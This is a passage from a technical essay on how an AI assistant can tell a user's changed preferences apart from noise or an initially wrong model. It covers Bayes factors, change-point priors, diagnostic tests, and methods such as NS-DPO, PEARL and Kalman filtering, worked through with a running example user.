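Judgments of AI answers seem to be at least as noisy, going by the 68 per cent repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Someone who picks one side with probability 0.8, Maya's early rate for brief answers, would repeat her choice that often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of such a person would mispredict one choice in five. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, but they counted a move to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, so outright reversals may have been rarer than 32 per cent. With only ten people and 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be 60 or 75 per cent.

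People seem to answer more consistently when the question depends less on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their two ratings matched exactly in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and in 16 of 24 for overall similarity. On a five-point scale, the average change was a third of a point or less.

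How noisy an answer is depends on the question as well as the person. If Maya reverses an answer she would normally give without hesitation, that is much stronger evidence that her preferences have changed than if she switches between two options she likes about equally. An assistant that assumes the same noise rate for every question will read too much into reversals on close choices and too little into reversals on clear ones.

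Noise also doesn't always average out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in two collections of human judgments about AI outputs was biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. One person's noise can be biased too. If Maya clicks on the first version whenever she is in a hurry, and the detailed version usually comes first, a busy month will look like a new preference for detail.

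### Drift underneath the noise

Researchers can also detect slow change by repeating questions after both short and long gaps. If the amount of noise stays constant, it makes people contradict themselves as often after an hour as after a fortnight. Any extra disagreement over longer gaps suggests that their preferences have changed.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such movement with a larger version of the kidney study. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each. On average, participants gave their less usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when they found the pair hard. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on new pairs. The further apart two sessions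 were, the less their models' predictions matched, though the relation was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). The study lasted two weeks at most, which left little time for moral views to change.

The movement took different forms in different people. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median, once by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and once by how well their session models agreed. In the group of 147 who were steady on both measures, people relied more and more on whichever feature of the patients mattered most to them. In the group of 153 who were unsteady on both, the weights on different features shifted considerably from session to session. One type of model, trained separately on each participant's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. For the unsteady group, a model trained on a single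 session also tended to get worse the longer it was in use. (The size of the groups doesn't show how many people changed, because a split at the median always puts about half the participants on the unsteady side.)

Participants in the first group, who came to rely on one feature, may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an assistant should follow their later choices. Or they may have tired of reading eight facts about each patient and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, don't show why a person changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

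The shifting weights in the second group are ambiguous too. In simulations published in 2024, Keswani and colleagues distinguished *response noise*, where a person with fixed priorities wavers when two options are close, from *preference noise*, where the priorities themselves vary at random from one answer to the next. A learning algorithm that chose its questions carefully performed well with response noise, but with preference noise it did so only when the noise was small. Someone with a lot of preference noise will seem to have new priorities in every session, even though the pattern of variation never changes.

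### Predicting one's own change

An assistant could ask Maya whether she expects her preferences to last, but there is some reason to doubt her answer. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People recalled more change than people ten years younger predicted. In one experiment, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now. The paper concludes that people of all ages wrongly believe they have mostly finished changing.

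People plausibly underestimate how much their tastes will change, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Much of it compares predictions with memories, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. A more basic problem is that someone's best guess about a future taste doesn't show how much change they expect. Suppose Maya rates opera at 4 out of 7 and is sure that her rating will move by two points over the next decade, but has no idea in which direction. Her best single guess is still 4, so she would seem to be predicting no change even though she is certain her rating will change.

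The same problem affects a test that the HorizonBench data would allow. Participants predicted their own ratings for each of the remaining surveys, up to twelve weeks ahead. Li and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions were, but they suggest using them to look for *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. People with this bias should predict ratings that vary less over time than the ones they later give. But accurate predictions would also vary less, because nobody can predict the noise in their own answers. It would be better to ask Maya how likely she is to want something different in six months. An assistant could compare many such answers with what happened later, and learn how much weight to give them.

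### When engagement fades

Records of behaviour avoid the problems of surveys, but they measure only engagement. *PersonaMem-v3* tracked users' engagement with categories of online content over 30 days. Of 1,554 sustained trajectories, 77 per cent were *reinforced*, meaning the user kept coming back to the category. Another 13 per cent were diminishing, 8 per cent emerging, and 1 per cent short bursts.

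The 13 per cent shouldn't be read as a monthly rate of preference change, partly because the "users" are composites. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each artificial user's history from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests, so a fading trajectory may combine several people's behaviour. Also, nearly 64 per cent of the recorded events are skips, where somebody scrolled past an item. The researchers don't infer a dislike from a single skip, because the person may just be busy or distracted.

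Even a perfect record of what one person watched wouldn't settle whether their preferences had changed. Suppose Maya watches videos about marathon training every day until her race and then stops. She got what she needed from them and would watch them again before another race. Her preference hasn't changed in the sense that matters here, because she would make the same choice in the same circumstances. She might also watch fewer running videos because a new series takes up her evenings, or because the app shows her fewer of them. The reinforced trajectories are no easier to interpret, since people can keep watching something out of habit after they stop enjoying it.

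Fading engagement is still useful information. An assistant that keeps suggesting training plans after the race will annoy Maya whether or not her tastes have changed, so it should suggest them less often. But it shouldn't record that she has lost interest in running. To find out whether she has, it would have to offer her a running video when she has a free evening and a race coming up. If it keeps cutting back on running videos because she watches fewer of them, it will have fewer and fewer chances to find out.

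## Comparing the two explanations on the same record

So far, Maya's record has contained only her picks and their dates. Her assistant also knows what each question was about, and that extra column can be enough to decide between a changed preference and a model that was wrong from the start. Suppose that every question concerns either her work or her hobby, restoring old radios, and that her 30 picks break down like this:

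| | Work questions | Hobby questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choices 1 to 20 | 15 brief, 1 detailed | 1 brief, 3 detailed |
| Choices 21 to 30 | 2 brief, 0 detailed | 1 brief, 7 detailed |

The totals are the same as before, but in both the early and late periods, Maya nearly always picked the brief answer for work questions and usually picked the detailed one for hobby questions. The main change was in the mix of questions, which went from four-fifths work to four-fifths hobby.

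### A probability for each explanation

Three explanations are worth comparing. Maya may have picked the brief answer at a constant rate. Her rate may have changed after choice 20, whatever the subject. Or she may have had different rates for work and her hobby all along.

None of these explanations specifies the rates, so the assistant has to average over all the possible ones. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), a particular sequence of n choices containing k brief picks has the probability

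P = 1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k brief picks can fall among n choices. Under a uniform prior, every count of brief picks from 0 to n is equally likely, which gives 1/(n + 1), and all the orders with the same count share that probability equally. Two brief picks out of two, for example, have a probability of 1/3. Statisticians call this average the *marginal likelihood*, or simply the *evidence*. An explanation with two rates multiplies two such probabilities:

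- **Constant rate.** There are 19 brief picks in 30, and 31 × 54,627,300 gives a probability of 1 in about 1.69 billion.
- **Change after choice 20.** For 16 in 20, the probability is 1 in 101,745, and for 3 in 10 it is 1 in 1,320. Together they give 1 in about 134 million.
- **Subject.** For 17 in 18 on work, the probability is 1 in 342, and for 2 in 12 on the hobby it is 1 in 858. Together they give 1 in about 293,000.

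All three probabilities are tiny because any particular order of 30 picks is improbable. Only their ratios, called *Bayes factors*, matter. The Bayes factor is about 12.6 for the change over the constant rate, so an assistant that compared only those two would conclude that Maya had probably changed. But it is about 458 for the fixed preference that depends on subject over the change. *Approximate Bayes factors* (Raftery, 1996) classes a factor of 3 to 20 as "positive" evidence, 20 to 150 as strong, and anything above 150 as very strong.

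### The same totals with the opposite verdict

Suppose Maya had instead split her questions evenly between work and her hobby. In the first 20 choices, she picked the brief answer 8 times in 10 on each subject. In the last 10, she picked it once in 5 on work and twice in 5 on her hobby. The totals are still 16 of 20 and 3 of 10, so the record's probability is unchanged under both the constant-rate and change explanations. The subject explanation groups the same choices into 9 brief picks in 15 on work and 10 in 15 on the hobby, and the record's probability under it falls to 1 in about 3.85 billion. The record is about 29 times as probable under the change explanation.

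The table shows both records side by side, with each explanation's evidence divided by the constant-rate model's evidence. The model in the last row allows a separate rate for each subject in each period.

| Explanation | Questions moved from work to hobby | Questions evenly split throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 1 |
| Change after choice 20 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 5,771 | 0.44 |
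| Subject and change | 1,441 | 3.8 |

An assistant that had logged only lengths and dates could not have told these two records apart, so it would have had to diagnose both the same way.

### What an extra rate costs

On the evenly split record, the evidence for the subject explanation is less than half that for a constant rate, even though the subject explanation can reproduce a constant rate by setting its two rates equal. At its best setting, it fits the record about 7 per cent better than the constant rate does. Its evidence is lower because it also spreads probability over many records that did not occur, such as brief answers to all the work questions and none of the hobby ones.

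*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) illustrates this penalty with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits it, and so does a certain cubic formula with fractional coefficients. MacKay gives both kinds of rule the same starting probability and spreads it over all the numbers each rule could contain. The cubic family can produce a far greater variety of sequences, so it assigns less probability to each one. The simple rule therefore ends up about forty million times as probable, without any preference for simplicity being added by hand. For Maya, a change fits about 36.5 times as well as a constant rate when each uses its best setting, and averaging over all the settings reduces that advantage to 12.6.

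Because of the penalty, a record can also support the conclusion that nothing changed. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) discusses the basketball player Larry Bird, whose shooting percentage ranged from 21 to 92 over 44 games. A significance test did not reject the hypothesis that his chance of scoring was the same in every game, but it could not show whether the hypothesis was true or there were too few games to reject it. Kass and Raftery therefore proposed comparing this constant-chance model with one in which his chance varied from game to game. An assistant with a record of 30 choices has the same difficulty, since "no significant change" may only mean that it has seen very little of Maya.

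The size of the penalty depends on the prior, and *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) notes that some statisticians reject the whole approach for that reason. In Maya's case the dependence is mild. A common alternative prior that favours rates near 0 and 1 changes the factor of 12.6 to about 11, the 458 to about 880, and the 29 to about 36, but leaves the verdicts the same.

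### Unknown dates and starting odds

These calculations unfairly favor the change because they place it after choice 20, a date somebody picked after seeing the record. If the assistant has no idea when a change might have happened, it has to average over all 29 possible dates, and the result then depends on the order of her picks. Suppose her early detailed picks were choices 4, 9, 14 and 19, and her late brief picks were choices 24, 27 and 29. The best single date is after choice 18, where the evidence favors a change over a constant rate by 17 to 1. Most other dates do much worse, and the average is only about 2.8 to 1, which is "not worth more than a bare mention" on Raftery's scale.

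*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitoring system that responds to an alarm by scoring every possible split and reporting the one with the largest Bayes factor. This is a sensible way to estimate when a change happened, but the largest Bayes factor exaggerates the evidence that there was a change. When the date is unknown, the evenly split record still favors the change explanation over the subject explanation, but by about 6 to 1 instead of 29 to 1.

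The subject explanation should also start with a lower probability if the assistant had to search for it. If the assistant tried 20 features, such as place, weekday and device, before it found that subject worked, it should give subject only a twentieth of the starting probability. On the record where the questions moved from work to hobby, the fixed preference would still be about 100 times as probable as a change at an unknown date.

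Bayes factors measure only what the record adds to earlier beliefs. As Kass and Raftery put it, the odds after seeing the data are the Bayes factor multiplied by the odds before. From the survey evidence, about one change a year seemed reasonable. At that frequency, with one choice a week, the starting odds of exactly one change in the record against none are about 0.6 to 1. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 2.8 gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favour of a change over a constant rate. If changes happen once every four years, the same record leaves odds of about 2.5 to 1 against a change.

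The starting odds should also depend on the length of the record, because a longer record gives Maya more time to change. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017) treats this dependence as a defect in its own method. The starting probability of a change rose with the number of observations, whether or not a change had occurred, so the paper fixes the method by no longer treating all dates as equally likely. For a person, some increase with the length of the record is reasonable if the assumed rate of change is reasonable.

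No survey has measured how often people's preferences about answers depend on the subject, so the starting odds between a change and a dependence on subject are partly guesswork. But even if an assistant knew the date of any change, it would favour a change after the first record only if it had started out thinking a change more than 458 times as likely as a dependence on subject.

### Tests that separate the diagnoses

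Few real records are as clear as these two, so an assistant will usually need more than one test.

| Test | If her preference changed | If the model was wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the model to the old choices | The old choices show no pattern that the model missed | The old choices already contain the errors |
| Check what the errors follow | They follow the date | They follow the situation |
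| Repeat an old question in its old setting | She gives a new answer | She gives her old answer |
| Look for a life event and related shifts | An event precedes the break, and related preferences move too | The break needs no such event, and related preferences stay put |
| Compare similar users | Most of them carry on as before | Many show the same hidden pattern, or break at the same time |
| Ask her | She remembers wanting something else | She says she has always wanted this |

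The table leaves out waiting for more evidence because persistence does little to separate the two diagnoses. Maya will keep picking detailed answers for as long as she keeps asking about radios, whether or not she has changed. *PersonaMem-v3* and *PaperFlow* both rely on repeated evidence, but they use it to tell a change from noise.

**Refitting old choices** comes closest to testing for model error directly. In the record where the mix of questions changed, the first 20 choices alone favour separate rates for work and hobby by about 19 to 1. The model was already getting three of the four hobby questions wrong, but nobody noticed because there were so few. In the evenly split record, the first 20 choices favour a single rate by about 2.4 to 1, so there was no sign of such an error.

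This test can mislead if the assistant picks the feature to test after seeing the choices. An assistant that tries 20 features on 20 choices will probably find one that seems to matter, and correcting for the 20 attempts would cancel a factor of 19. The test can also miss an error that didn't show in the earlier choices. For example, it would miss the error if Maya's wish for sources had looked exactly like a wish for brevity until the upgrade.

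**Whether errors follow the date or the situation** is the question behind a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed. They compare the two periods on a shared mix of situations, weighted towards those that were common in both. Say the assistant always predicts a brief pick, so its error rate rose from 20 to 70 per cent. In the record where the questions moved, their weighting gives work and hobby equal shares. The calculation then goes in three steps:

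1. With the early responses, moving from the early mix to the shared mix raises the error rate from 20 to about 41 per cent.
2. On the shared mix, replacing the early responses with the late ones raises it from about 41 to 44 per cent.
3. With the late responses, moving from the shared mix to the late mix raises it from 44 to 70 per cent.

Only about 3 of the 50 points come from changed responses, and the rest come from the changed mix. In the evenly split record, all 50 points come from changed responses.

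The method can only compare situations that occurred in both periods. If Maya had asked nothing about radios in the first 20 choices, the assistant could not have known how she used to answer such questions. Even in this record, one comparison uses only two work questions from the later period.

An average can also hide a failure in one kind of situation. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts hospital readmissions with 85 per cent accuracy in one hospital and 83 per cent in another. That small difference may hide a serious drop for some patients. The paper's method first tests whether any sizeable group has suffered a large drop because of changed cases or changed responses. If one has, it tests whether a few variables are enough to explain the drop. The method keeps every explanation that the data don't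 rule out, so many will remain when there is little data. For Maya, "subject", "weekday" and "device" might all remain.

The largest risk is an unrecorded variable. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients. If disease severity changes over time, the relation between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as before. When nobody has recorded severity, observational data alone cannot establish that the treatment's effect stayed the same.

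A drift score based on the wrong measures can also count a change in someone's situation as a change in their tastes. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026), a study of Amazon reviews, bases a customer's "preference drift" on how much the mix of product categories changed between months, how much the customer's ratings varied, and how many products were new to them. By this measure, even the steadiest quarter of customers seemed to change substantially. But 92 per cent of the products in a typical period were new to the customer, and someone who buys a phone in May and a coat in October probably needed different things without changing their tastes.

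**Repeating an old question** deliberately restores the old situation, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for it to recur. After the 30 choices in the first record, the subject explanation predicts a brief pick on the next work question with probability 0.9, and the change explanation with probability one third. A brief pick would multiply the odds in favour of the subject explanation by 2.7, while a detailed pick would multiply the odds in favour of a change by 6.7. Three brief picks in a row would favour the subject explanation by about 13 to 1. Another hobby question would be nearly useless, because both explanations predict a detailed pick.

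The assistant should reuse the original pair of answers instead of writing new ones. If Maya picks the brief answer from the old pair but the detailed one from a new pair, the difference probably comes from the answers and not from a change in her. One repetition proves little, since people often contradict themselves on close choices. She may also recognise the question and repeat her earlier pick to be consistent. The test restores her old setting but not her old beliefs, so a different pick may reflect something she has learned since.

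**A life event** makes a change more plausible and can suggest what the new preference is. When Li and colleagues built HorizonBench, they showed annotators a simulated user's earlier preference and messages about a later life event, then asked which of five values now described the user. The majority chose the intended value for 52 of 60 questions. But the events had been written to cause those changes, so the result shows that people can often guess the direction of a change, not that they can tell whether one took place.

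An event can also change someone's circumstances without changing her preferences. Suppose Maya retired around choice 20. An assistant might conclude that retirement gave her a new taste for detail, when it had only led her to ask fewer questions about work and more about radios. A change in one preference can also affect related ones. In HorizonBench, for example, a change in diet can affect which restaurants someone likes, and then which outings they plan. If Maya also started choosing longer films and slower recipes, the case for a broad change in her would be stronger. But a single missing feature can distort several estimated preferences at once, and so can a brother using her account.

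**Comparing similar users** adds information that Maya's record lacks. Kass and Raftery describe an experiment on a strain of bacteria in which measurements from 12 other strains helped the researchers judge what sort of difference to expect. Similarly, if most people who ask about both work and hobbies want longer answers about their hobbies, the subject explanation should start with better odds. If thousands of people began picking detailed answers in the week of an upgrade, the upgrade is a better explanation than thousands of separate changes of taste. The comparison misleads when similar people share an event that does change them, such as the start of a university course, or when Maya isn't like the people the assistant matched her with.

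**Asking her** is the most direct test, though it has a drawback. It can also reveal explanations the assistant never considered, such as the borrowed account. But people may believe they always felt the way they do now, or invent a change to explain what the assistant has just pointed out. Li and colleagues asked real people about perceived change at the end of a 13-week study, but they don't report comparing those answers with the ratings. If Maya's memory were right four times in five under either diagnosis, her answer would multiply the odds by 4. That would matter next to a factor of 2.8, but hardly next to one of 458. Asking about a specific case ("would you still want the short version of this?") is probably better than asking how she has changed in general.

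### When both diagnoses are true

A model can be wrong about someone who has also changed. Suppose that in Maya's first 20 choices, as in the first record, she picked the brief answer for 15 of 16 work questions and 1 of 4 hobby questions. In the next 10, she picked it for only 1 of 6 work questions and none of the 4 hobby questions. The assistant was wrong from the start to ignore the subject, and Maya also seems to have changed her mind about work. An explanation with a fixed rate for her hobby and a rate for work that changed after choice 20 fits these choices better than one with a change that ignores subject, by about 14 to 1, and better than one with two fixed rates, by about 150 to 1.

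An assistant that considered only the two pure diagnoses would choose the change, which is half right, and would discard everything it knew about her hobby along with its outdated belief about work. The first record favours two fixed rates over a version in which only her rate for work changed, but only by 2.4 to 1, because just two of her last ten questions were about work. That record gives the assistant good evidence that the subject matters, but very little about whether her taste at work has stayed the same.

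Partial changes can also leave errors of different sizes. *PEARL* scored responses on eight qualities that users had said mattered to them, then reversed simulated preferences partway through. After the reversal, prediction errors were larger and lasted longer for users who had stated a strong preference for helpfulness, fluency or factuality, but not for those who had stated one for creativity or values. A single overall error rate would have hidden this difference. The difference may partly reflect how well each scoring rule worked, though, because the rules were simple (for example, a varied vocabulary counted as creativity).

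To handle mixed cases, an assistant must be able to narrow a belief as well as replace it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) discusses an assistant that has recorded a user's wish for detailed technical explanations and then reads a request for short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, or may want brevity only in stand-up meetings. The paper's system can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to a particular setting, revise it, hold the new claim back until more evidence arrives, or ask. When the setting had changed, the right response was most often to limit the old belief, and the system did so in 71 per cent of cases. A simpler memory that overwrites whatever a new statement contradicts did so in 4 per cent. The system probably benefited from training on conversations from the same generator as the test, but a memory that overwrites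 has almost no way to represent someone who wants detail in some settings and brevity in others.

### When the right explanation is missing

*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* states the usual guarantee that Bayes factors will choose the correct model, given enough data, if it is among those compared. Unless it is, a factor of 458 shows only that one explanation is much better than the other. *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) warns that both may be far from the truth and that the factor generally does not reveal this.

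An explanation that doesn't clearly beat coin tossing explains little, even if it is the best of those on offer, so one protection is to include coin tossing as a deliberately uninformative rival. A fair coin gives any particular record of 30 picks a probability of about 1 in 1.07 billion. Coin tossing beats the constant rate, which had to leave its rate open, by about 1.6 to 1. A change after choice 20 beats coin tossing by only 8 to 1, while the subject explanation beats it by about 3,700 to 1 on the first record.

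The assistant can also check whether the winning explanation would normally produce a record like the real one. If Maya's two rates were fixed, her picks within each subject should appear in random order. Of her 2 brief picks in 12 hobby questions, one came in the first 4 questions and the other in the last 8, which would happen by chance about 48 per cent of the time. Her only detailed pick on work came in the first 16 of 18 questions, which would happen about 89 per cent of the time. Neither result would be unusual if the rates were fixed, so the record is consistent with the subject explanation.

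An explanation can pass the check and still be false. Suppose Maya always asks about work at her desk and about radios on the sofa, and she really wants something short to read between meetings. Subject, place and time pressure would then predict the same picks, and no check on the existing record could separate them. Their predictions would differ for a work question she asked from the sofa on a Sunday. If her picks there surprised the assistant, it would need an explanation it hadn't yet considered, and as MacKay writes, "Bayes does not tell you how to invent models".

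## How fast to learn when preferences may be moving

Maya will probably ask her next question before her assistant has worked out why its predictions failed. To answer, the assistant needs an estimate of what she wants, which depends on how much weight it gives her old choices. Weighting them all equally assumes that she hasn't changed. *Nonstationary preference learning* means learning preferences from data without assuming that they stayed fixed while the data came in. In practice, this mostly means deciding how quickly to reduce the weight of older evidence.

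### Windows, restarts and discounts

A *sliding window* uses only the most recent choices. A *restart* uses all choices until a change-point detector signals a change, then discards them and starts over. *Exponential discounting* keeps every choice but multiplies the weight of each old one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at every step.

Take Maya's 30 choices in the order used earlier, with detailed picks at choices 4, 9, 14 and 19 and, among the last ten, brief picks at 24, 27 and 29. The methods give very different estimates of how likely she is to pick the brief answer next:

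| Method | Chance of a brief pick |
|---|---|
| All 30 choices, equally weighted | 63 per cent |
| Window of the last 20 | 55 per cent |
| Discount with γ = 0.95 | 55 per cent |
| Discount with γ = 0.9 | 48 per cent |
| Window of the last 10, or restart after choice 20 | 30 per cent |

If Maya changed after choice 20, the bottom row is the best estimate, but it rests on only ten choices, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. A restart suits someone who changes rarely and abruptly, if the alarm is right. If the alarm is false, the assistant discards 20 choices that were still informative. A window needs no alarm, but somebody has to guess its length, and each choice goes from full weight to none as soon as it falls outside the window.

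Discounting is gentler, but the estimate never settles. If Maya had a steady rate of 80 per cent, an estimate with γ = 0.95 would typically be off by about 6 percentage points however long she used the assistant, compared with about 1 point for an equal weighting of 1,000 choices.

### NS-DPO: a discount in the training loss

Son and colleagues built discounting into the training of language models. They started from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that trains a model straight from comparisons, without first building a separate reward model. Their version, NS-DPO, assumes a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on the date:

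P(a preferred to a′ at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(a′, t))

The goal is to learn the reward at the present time, T. Training therefore minimises

loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) · log σ(r(a, T) − r(a′, T))

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons, a is the answer the person preferred, and t is when they preferred it. DPO has no explicit reward, so r stands for how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the original model did, on a logarithmic scale. A comparison from the latest step, t = T − 1, has weight 1. With γ = 0.95, one from ten steps earlier has weight 0.60, and one from 20 steps earlier 0.36. Setting γ to 1 would give back ordinary DPO.

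With one comparison per step, the weights 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the whole past counts for no more than about 20 fresh comparisons, however long the record. If Maya keeps picking the brief answer 3 times in 10, the discounted estimate should fall below one half after about four more choices, compared with about 20 without discounting.

The effective memory of 20 assumes one choice per time step, because γ applies to each step. If the assistant counted in days while Maya made one choice a week, each choice would have 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 times the weight of the next, and the effective memory would be only about 3.

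How should one choose γ? For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues derive the value

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where B is the total distance that the true preferences move, d is the number of features and T is the number of steps. More movement calls for a lower γ. Their guarantee then shrinks with the number of comparisons n as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. With fixed preferences, standard methods achieve n^(−1/2), which takes only four times as much. The formula also requires B, and nobody knows in advance how far a real person's preferences will move.

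### Drift made in the laboratory

Son and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with 100 time steps and 20 comparisons per step. The preferences stayed fixed for the first third, changed gradually during the second, and stayed fixed again during the last. NS-DPO predicted more than 80 per cent of new comparisons correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the roughly 0.94 that their formula would give. A sliding window that covered only the final stable stretch eventually did about as well, but it needed more training steps. Longer windows did worse.

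They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift:

- **Opinion groups.** Answers to survey questions about global issues moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO predicted over 60 per cent of the final preferences, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignored time. Adding the date to each prompt didn't noticeably help ordinary DPO.
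- **A switch of judge.** One automated reward model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. When it reversed 70 per cent or fewer, the two methods performed about equally.
- **A switch of criterion.** The labels first favoured helpfulness and later safety. When this change was gradual, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

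NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when nothing changed, which suggests that discounting does little harm when data are plentiful, as they were here. The dataset with the switch of judge had about 100 comparisons per step, so γ = 0.95 left a total weight of nearly 2,000 comparisons, 100 times what it would leave for Maya. Plentiful data also explain why a wide range of γ values worked in the artificial test, where even γ = 0.5 kept the equivalent of 40 comparisons, compared with the two it would leave for Maya.

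In the helpfulness and safety experiments, Son and colleagues also set γ using the true date of the switch, which an assistant would have to estimate. Their rule gives 0.91 for a switch halfway through and 0.77 for one at step 80. More importantly, no individual changed their mind in any of these datasets. The researchers replaced one source of labels with another, so more recent labels were always at least as good a guide to the final preferences. They did not include a person with stable preferences who alternates between situations, where discounting should do the most harm.

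### Forgetting for one person, and only in part

NS-DPO trains one model on a stored dataset. Several later systems update a model of each user as new evidence arrives, and some try to forget selectively. For example, if Maya starts to want longer answers, her assistant should still remember that she likes a formal tone.

*PEARL* tracks the uncertainty in its estimate for each combination of features it has learned. Each observation normally reduces that uncertainty. But if the latest prediction error is larger than the running average for that user, the system raises the uncertainty for the features of the answer it just showed and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. This makes it more likely to try answers with those features.

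After the researchers reversed the ratings of half the users, *PEARL* averaged a reward of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same system without selective forgetting averaged 0.616, the best sliding window averaged 0.560, and random choice averaged 0.542. With no reversal, *PEARL* averaged 0.681, and a version that always chose the answer with the highest predicted reward averaged 0.684.

The comparison with sliding windows is weaker evidence than it seems. The windows held the latest 200 to 1,000 interactions pooled across 1,500 users, which is less than one interaction per user on average. The scores were also measured after ten passes through the same interactions. After one pass, the advantage over always choosing the predicted best was small and not statistically significant. The simulated change reversed a user's entire ranking, so the experiment didn't test users who change their minds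 about length but keep their taste in tone.

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also uses surprise to decide when to learn. The system keeps a compact summary of each user and uses it to adjust a language model. It then runs a form of CUSUM on how much worse the adjusted model predicts new text than the unadjusted model does. When this raises an alarm, the system updates the summary rather than restarting completely. In a partly artificial test with film ratings, it followed reversed preferences for some genres and kept what it had learned earlier about genres the new ratings didn't cover.

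*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that trains only on the most novel part of each new batch of a user's writing. A text scores highly if it is unexpectedly hard for the personalised model to predict but fluent according to an ordinary language model. Training on this selection worked 8.0 per cent better than training on everything. The fluency requirement keeps out gibberish but would not keep out a well-written message from Maya's brother.

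Unlike most others in this area, Kim and Kim used real dated histories, made up of researchers' abstracts and shoppers' reviews. Users' texts from the first and last of five periods differed about 2 to 7 times as much as random samples from the same user did. Kim and Kim do not treat every such difference as a changed preference. A researcher who moves to a new subject will use different words without wanting anything different from an assistant.

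Other recent systems can also follow simulated changes. In *PREFER* (2026), which summarises product reviews, estimates of the user's interests lagged behind a gradual shift from one aspect of a product to another. The version that chose some of its evidence at random recovered better, because it was less likely to keep showing only what the user used to care about. *COPE* (2026) simulated a change by giving one user's learned profile to a different user and continuing to train. The personalisation score dipped slightly and soon recovered. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) introduced three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and the model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. However, the preferences were compatible, so the model did not have to forget any of them.

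### The same surprise can call for different speeds

It is tempting to conclude that an assistant should learn faster when it is more surprised. The *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, shows why this can be wrong. The filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of the latest prediction error, and that fraction is

weight = (P + q) / (P + q + r)

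P is the current uncertainty about the person's preference, q is how much the preference is expected to move between observations, and r is the noise in a single observation. All three are variances, meaning average squared distances from the mean.

Suppose Maya trims or extends each answer to the length she wants. The assistant thinks she wants 200 words, and she extends an answer to 600. If we measure lengths in hundreds of words, P = 1 means the estimate is typically off by 100 words, and r = 4 means a single edit typically misses her real preference by 200.

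| Expected movement q | Noise r | Typical error | Weight | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 224 words | 0.2 | 280 words |
| 3 | 4 | 283 words | 0.5 | 400 words |
| 0 | 9 | 316 words | 0.1 | 240 words |
| 0 | 7 | 283 words | 0.125 | 250 words |

The typical error is the square root of P + q + r. Assistants in the second and last rows should expect errors of the same size, but the one in the second row should learn four times as fast. If an assistant's errors have recently grown, it can't tell from their size alone whether to learn faster because Maya's preferences are changing or slower because her edits have become less informative.

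The simpler methods correspond to different assumptions about q. If q is 0, the weight keeps falling as P shrinks, from 1/5 to 1/6 to 1/7 and so on, which amounts to averaging all the evidence. If q is positive and constant, the weight settles at a fixed value, and the filter becomes exponential discounting with γ equal to 1 minus that weight. With r = 4, discounting at γ = 0.95 is right for someone whose ideal length typically wanders by about 10 words between observations, but it is a poor fit for someone who starts a new job and wants 400 more words from that day on.

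### Inferring movement and noise together

An assistant usually knows neither q nor r. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, studied learners who must infer both from the same observations. The paper's terms are *volatility* for movement and *stochasticity* for noise. Both make outcomes harder to predict, but they leave different patterns over time. If Maya's preference has moved, her next edit should be close to the surprising one, but if the surprising edit was noise, the next should fall back towards her old average. Movement therefore raises the similarity between neighbouring observations (their *autocorrelation*), while noise lowers it.

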